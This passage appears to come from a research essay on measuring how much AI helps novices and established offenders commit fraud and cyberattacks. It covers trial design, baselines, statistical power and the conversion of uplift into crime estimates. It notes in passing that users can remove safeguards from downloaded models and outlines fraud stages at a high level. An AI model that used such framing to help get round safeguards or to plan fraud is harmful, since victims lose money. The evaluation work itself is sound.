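A person who has never committed fraud and a gang that already runs phishing sites could get very different things from the same AI system. Evaluators therefore have to specify which group they are studying and recruit participants who resemble it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit, and that most studies will likely use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Students who signed up for a study will probably persist longer than the impatient offenders Gottfredson and Hirschi describe, although they don't have the prospect of stolen money to motivate them. If researchers record each participant's age, programming experience and experience with AI, they can at least report results separately for those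 closest to the group of interest.

Choosing the tasks for an evaluation also means choosing which offenders it represents. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To judge which attacks were likely, they relied partly on how established hacking groups in over 20 countries had used AI. Many such groups work for governments and already have skilled staff. Tests based on their methods are useful to the organisations these groups attack, but may leave out the simple frauds a beginner would try.

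### The crime script and its bottleneck

The next step is to list the stages of the crime, from preparation to spending the money. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, which begins with research on the target and ends with the attacker achieving his goal, such as copying files. A spy may be finished at that point, but a study of crime needs extra stages for payment and laundering.

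They then look for bottlenecks by asking how much time, effort and knowledge each stage requires of a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Stages where AI might sharply reduce these demands get the most testing. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

This saves effort, but researchers could overlook a bottleneck that AI doesn't ease. If a shortage of money mules limits a fraud and AI can't recruit mules, there may be nothing to test at that stage. The shortage still limits how many frauds offenders can complete, so the final estimate has to include that limit.

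A hard step is a bottleneck only if the ways round it are hard too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the formula for an attacker who can get into a network either by phishing or through a software flaw:

**chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance through a flaw)**

If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw, an attacker who tries both succeeds 44% of the time. Researchers who tested only the software flaw would put the success rate at 20%, less than half the actual rate.

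Rodriguez and colleagues finally combine the results into a "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to common or critical stages. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. An average like this suits time and money, which add up across a script, better than ability, because an offender who lacks one necessary ability can't complete the script. Suppose an attack takes a skilled intruder 100 hours, 80 of them to find a way in, and AI cuts those 80 hours to eight. The attack now takes 28 hours, so he could carry out about 3.6 times as many, but a novice who can't do the other 20 hours of work still can't carry out any.

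### The baseline

In the design that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, people in the comparison group work without AI but can use search engines, documentation and other resources normally available to them. For many crimes those resources include things that criminals sell. Suppose that researchers ask novices to set up a working imitation of a phishing site on a closed network, with these invented results:

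| Help available | Share who finish |
|---|---|
| Web search | 10% |
| Web search and AI | 28% |
| Web search and a kit | 60% |
| Web search, a kit and AI | 63% |

AI adds 18 percentage points for people who wouldn't buy a kit and three for people who would. If half of the willing novices would buy one, the average gain is 10.5 points. A trial without the kit would show a gain of 18 points. Researchers can't hand out real criminal software, but they can build a harmless copy that does the same job. They can also ask participants how much they would pay for it and whether they would trust the seller.

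The baseline must also specify which AI people already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that companies' definitions of dangerous capability often leave this unclear. A company deciding whether to release a model will want to compare it with the models already available, but a government that wants to know what AI has done to crime should use a baseline of no AI. The company's comparison can hide a large cumulative change. If four successive models raise the completion rate from 10% to 13%, 17%, 22% and 28%, no model adds more than six points, but together they add 18.

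People in the comparison group may also use AI secretly. If a fifth of them did so in the example without kits, the group's completion rate would rise from 10% to 13.6%, and the measured gain would fall from 18 points to 14.4. The guidelines therefore recommend monitoring what participants use. They also recommend keeping the same version of the model throughout, so that an update doesn't change the test halfway through.

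### Completion

Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three arms in each experiment: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

**uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone**

In the example without kits, this is 28% ÷ 10% = 2.8. The ratio is easy to understand and lets researchers compare tasks with different scores. It is less useful for predicting crime, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.28% gives the same ratio but adds only a hundredth as many capable people. A trial meant to inform predictions about crime should report the two percentages as well.

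The ratio is also unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If nobody does, it becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has enabled someone to cause a harm they previously couldn't. But in a small trial, nobody may succeed just by chance. If 10% of people can complete a task without AI, there is a 35% chance that none of ten participants will (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

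Testing the AI both alone and with novices shows how much the person still matters. Suppose the AI completes the task 40% of the time alone, but novices who use it complete the task only 28% of the time. The novices are lowering the completion rate, perhaps by interrupting the AI or following only half of its advice. Their rate could then rise without any improvement in the AI, because they learned not to interfere. Rodriguez and colleagues' tests would measure what the AI can do, but not how far novices fall short of it.

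To measure the later steps, researchers should start some participants partway through the script, with the earlier steps already done. Otherwise few people reach the later steps, as probably happened in RAND's trial of novice hackers, and the trial yields little data on them. Participants who start at a later step may be less capable than those who would have completed the earlier steps themselves, so the trial also needs some participants who attempt the whole script.

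Testing on real victims would be unethical and illegal, so any such test needs a substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and the need for persuasion, and trusting a substitute only if it predicts performance on similar tasks well enough. They suggest in one place that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. A substitute that met only the weaker standard would be little use for estimating crime.

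This problem is less severe for fraud than for biological weapons, the subject of most uplift studies. The phishing email and romance-baiting experiments closely resembled real fraud up to the point where the victim pays.

### Cost and persistence

Completion rates are a poor measure of how AI affects the number of crimes people commit, because people who could already finish the task show no gain. For existing offenders, the useful measures are the hours and money spent per completed crime. Rodriguez and colleagues propose timing how long a stage takes with AI and testing whether the AI can repeat it against several targets. A study should also count the remaining human work, such as checking the AI's output or answering victims, since this may become the new limit on how many crimes one person can attempt.

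Measuring persistence requires a longer trial. Researchers could invite participants back for optional sessions over several weeks and record who returns, who practises in between and where people give up. Someone paid $50 for every session may keep coming long after a would-be offender would have lost interest, so later sessions should pay only for results. The trial would still measure interest in a legal challenge rather than in crime, but comparing the groups with and without AI may show whether early success keeps beginners going.

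### How many participants

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. If *p*₁ is the completion rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it:

**people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 7.85 applies to a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at the 5% significance level, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Stricter standards replace it with a larger number:

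| Standard | To detect 10% against 28% | To detect 10% against 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% significance | 71 per group | About 680 per group |
| 95% power, 5% significance | 117 per group | About 1,130 per group |
| 80% power, 0.5% significance | 120 per group | About 1,160 per group |

A trial with 39 people in each group would miss a rise from 10% to 28% nearly half the time. RAND would have had groups of about that size if half of its participants were novices. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies, most of them smaller still. Only five report how many people took part, and none of those had more than 100 participants. None of the nine was about fraud.

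Testing whether AI helps novices more than technical participants matters most for judging whether it brings in new offenders, but it takes far more people. Suppose AI raises completion from 10% to 28% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants. A trial would need about 370 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that novices gain more.

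Recruiting on that scale is possible but difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, drew 527 usable teams from more than 7,000 people invited, of whom over 2,000 registered. An even split across four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups would give about 44 teams per combination.

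Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical standard should be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also want only mild corrections for multiple comparisons, since strict ones could hide a real danger. The guidelines for AI trials set 0.5% significance for new causal claims, because weak evidence often fails to hold up. A fraud study with six stages and three offender groups involves 18 comparisons, which at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if AI had no effect. It seems sensible to use the lenient standard to decide which results to test again, and the strict one before claiming that a model makes people better at crime.

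Claims of safety need the same care. If 10% of people finished the task in both groups of 71, the result would still be compatible with a rise of nearly ten points. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose beforehand the largest effect they would regard as harmless and check whether the data rule out anything bigger. They suggest basing this limit on an effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. That may suit weapons, but it is far too high for a common crime, because it would treat an increase from 10% to 28%, a 2.8-fold uplift, as harmless.

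Vaccaro and colleagues suggest keeping up with new models by estimating each one's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and recruiting people again only when the estimate is worrying. Such a formula would be rough because there are so few good trials to fit it to, and one fitted to chatbots would probably have missed the jump when agents began to carry out the work themselves. Running the AI alone on the same tasks after every release, as RAND did in its retest, would catch such a change.

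### From the trial to an estimate of crime

The results can then go into the formula that multiplies the number of willing people by the share who are able, the attempts each makes and the success rate. Suppose that 10,000 novices would commit a fraud if they could. The trial found that AI raises the share who are able from 10% to 28%. Suppose also that each able novice makes 20 attempts a year and that 1% of attempts succeed.

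Suppose also that 300 established offenders each make 60 attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and that AI saves each of them enough time to make 90 attempts a year.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds by novices | 200 | 560 | |
| Frauds by established offenders | 1,800 | 2,700 | |
| Total if nothing limits it | 2,000 | 3,260 | 63% |
| Total if offenders can cash out only 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
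| Total after subtracting other crimes replaced | 2,000 | 2,280 | 14% |

The last row assumes that 30% of the 400 added frauds replace other crimes the same people would have committed. After this adjustment, the trial's 2.8-fold uplift corresponds to a 14% increase in crime.

Without the limit on cashing out, the number of people able to commit the fraud rises by 138%, from 1,300 to 3,100, while the number of frauds rises by 63%. Novices account for only 360 of the 1,260 extra frauds, so a trial that recruited only novices would miss most of the increase. With the limit in place, established offenders alone could use all the capacity for cashing out. They probably have better contacts, so novices might complete fewer frauds than before, even though many more of them know how to commit them.

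Changing the assumptions shows which ones deserve more research. If the AI let every novice do the technical work, the final figure would still be 14%. If offenders found a way to cash out 10% more frauds, the figure would rise to 22%. Better evidence about money mules would therefore improve this estimate more than a larger trial of novices. Without the limit on cashing out, persistence matters a good deal, because the newly able novices would add only 90 frauds rather than 360 if they made five attempts each instead of 20.

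The example also assumes that every novice uses the AI. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that capability tests don't show whether attackers will adopt a tool, because adoption also depends on circumstances outside the model. If only half of the novices used the AI, 19% of all novices would be able to commit the fraud, and they would commit 380 frauds.

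Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try a similar calculation for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For nine kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts by each, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change these factors for ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it also means the estimates are weakest on the number of attackers.

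For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The resulting estimates suggested that AI does not consistently help beginners more or less than skilled attackers. This evidence is weak because, on ransomware, the language models' estimates of the total increase were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they did not model how defenders would respond.

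Anterola and colleagues use a shorter formula that multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm from each. They also adjust for how a company releases its model, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. They chose the values in their cyberattack example for illustration. Their formula combines the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes into a single number, so it can estimate total harm but not whether the harm comes from more criminals or from more attempts by each criminal.

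### What outside data could add

A laboratory can't measure how many people would risk arrest to commit a crime, or which other crimes they would give up. Estimating either requires evidence from outside the laboratory, and total losses are too coarse a measure.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculates that a 20% increase would add $100 billion, but concludes that nobody could detect such a change directly in the available figures. About $100 billion of the total is spending on defence, which wouldn't automatically rise with crime, so losses and clean-up costs would have to grow by about 25% to add $100 billion. Even that increase would be well within the estimate's uncertainty.

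Complaints to the police miss most fraud. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) notes that the FBI's figures are mainly American, and that in earlier years they counted voice-cloning fraud under business email compromise rather than as its own category.

Victim surveys also pick up unreported fraud, but they need very large samples to detect changes in rare crimes. If 7% of adults suffered some kind of fraud in a year, a survey would need a little over 11,000 people each year to detect a 14% increase. To detect the same percentage increase in a fraud that affected one adult in a thousand, it would need more than 850,000. Surveys can therefore show whether fraud as a whole is rising, but not whether AI has increased one of its rarer forms.

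Prices of criminal services could show which step limits the number of frauds. If AI makes fake websites easy to build, the price of phishing kits should fall. If the extra phishers then compete for the same money mules, the mules should be able to charge more. Both changes together would suggest that the technical barrier had fallen and that cashing out was the limiting step. A fall in kit prices alone may only mean that demand has dropped, so researchers also need some record of sales.

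Police records are the best place to look for people new to fraud. If AI brings people into fraud, the share of arrested fraudsters with no earlier record should rise, and it should rise more for frauds that once took technical skill than for those that never did. A first arrest is not always a first offence, and beginners may be easier to catch. Comparing types of fraud helps with both problems, as long as the police haven't changed which types they pursue. The main drawback is that an arrest can come long after the crime.

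AI companies can collect data fastest. They can see how many accounts ask for help with a crime, how much the users seem to know and whether they come back after a refusal. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies and security analysts build a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. This could help show whether people who ask beginners' questions go on to attack anyone. But companies don't see what people do with downloaded models, and a rise in detected misuse may only mean that detection has improved. Companies also have a commercial interest in how the figures look, so outside researchers would need access to the underlying records.

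Lukosiute and colleagues suggest other signs, including AI-written code in malware samples and changes in the jobs that fraud operations need to fill. If a scam compound stopped recruiting people to write messages but still recruited people to move money, that would be good evidence of which work AI had replaced.

None of these sources isolates the effect of AI. Researchers can learn more by writing down their predictions before a new model comes out. In the worked example, they would predict a fall in the price of kits, a rise in the price of mules, more first-time offenders trying the fraud and a much smaller rise in completed frauds. If the price of mules didn't change, the assumption that cashing out is limited would probably be wrong.

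### Acting before the crime data arrive

By the time surveys and police records show an increase in crime, thousands of people may have lost money and the AI system may be impossible to withdraw, as happened with Artex. On this view, requiring crime data before acting amounts to deciding not to act.

The objection is right that companies and governments can't wait for proof, but an uncertain estimate is often enough to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose each of the 280 net frauds in the example would cost its victim $2,000, or $560,000 a year in total. If there is a 50% chance that the estimate is right and a 50% chance that fraud doesn't increase, the expected loss is $280,000 a year. A safeguard that prevented a quarter of that loss would be worth $70,000 a year, and a company should adopt it now if it costs honest users less than that. Banning the model for millions of lawful users would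 require much stronger evidence.

Whether the decision to release a model can be reversed also matters. A company that runs the model on its own servers can start with tight limits and relax them later, or add limits when misuse appears. Once it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can do neither, so it has to rely almost entirely on laboratory tests and should leave a wide margin for error. It should run those tests with the safeguards removed, because users will remove them.

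The danger of waiting also differs between kinds of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues' preference for false alarms makes most sense for a weapon that could kill many people at once. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents. A government that reacts to fraud six months late allows six months of additional losses, which is bad but limited, and it can use the early cases to correct its estimate.

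Precautions make the later data harder to interpret. If a company adds a safeguard and fraud doesn't rise, the safeguard may have worked or the danger may never have existed. The company could introduce the safeguard in some countries a few months before others and compare what happens, much as Collier and colleagues did with the British adverts about booters. Some offenders would pretend to be in a country without the safeguard, which would make it look less effective than it is.
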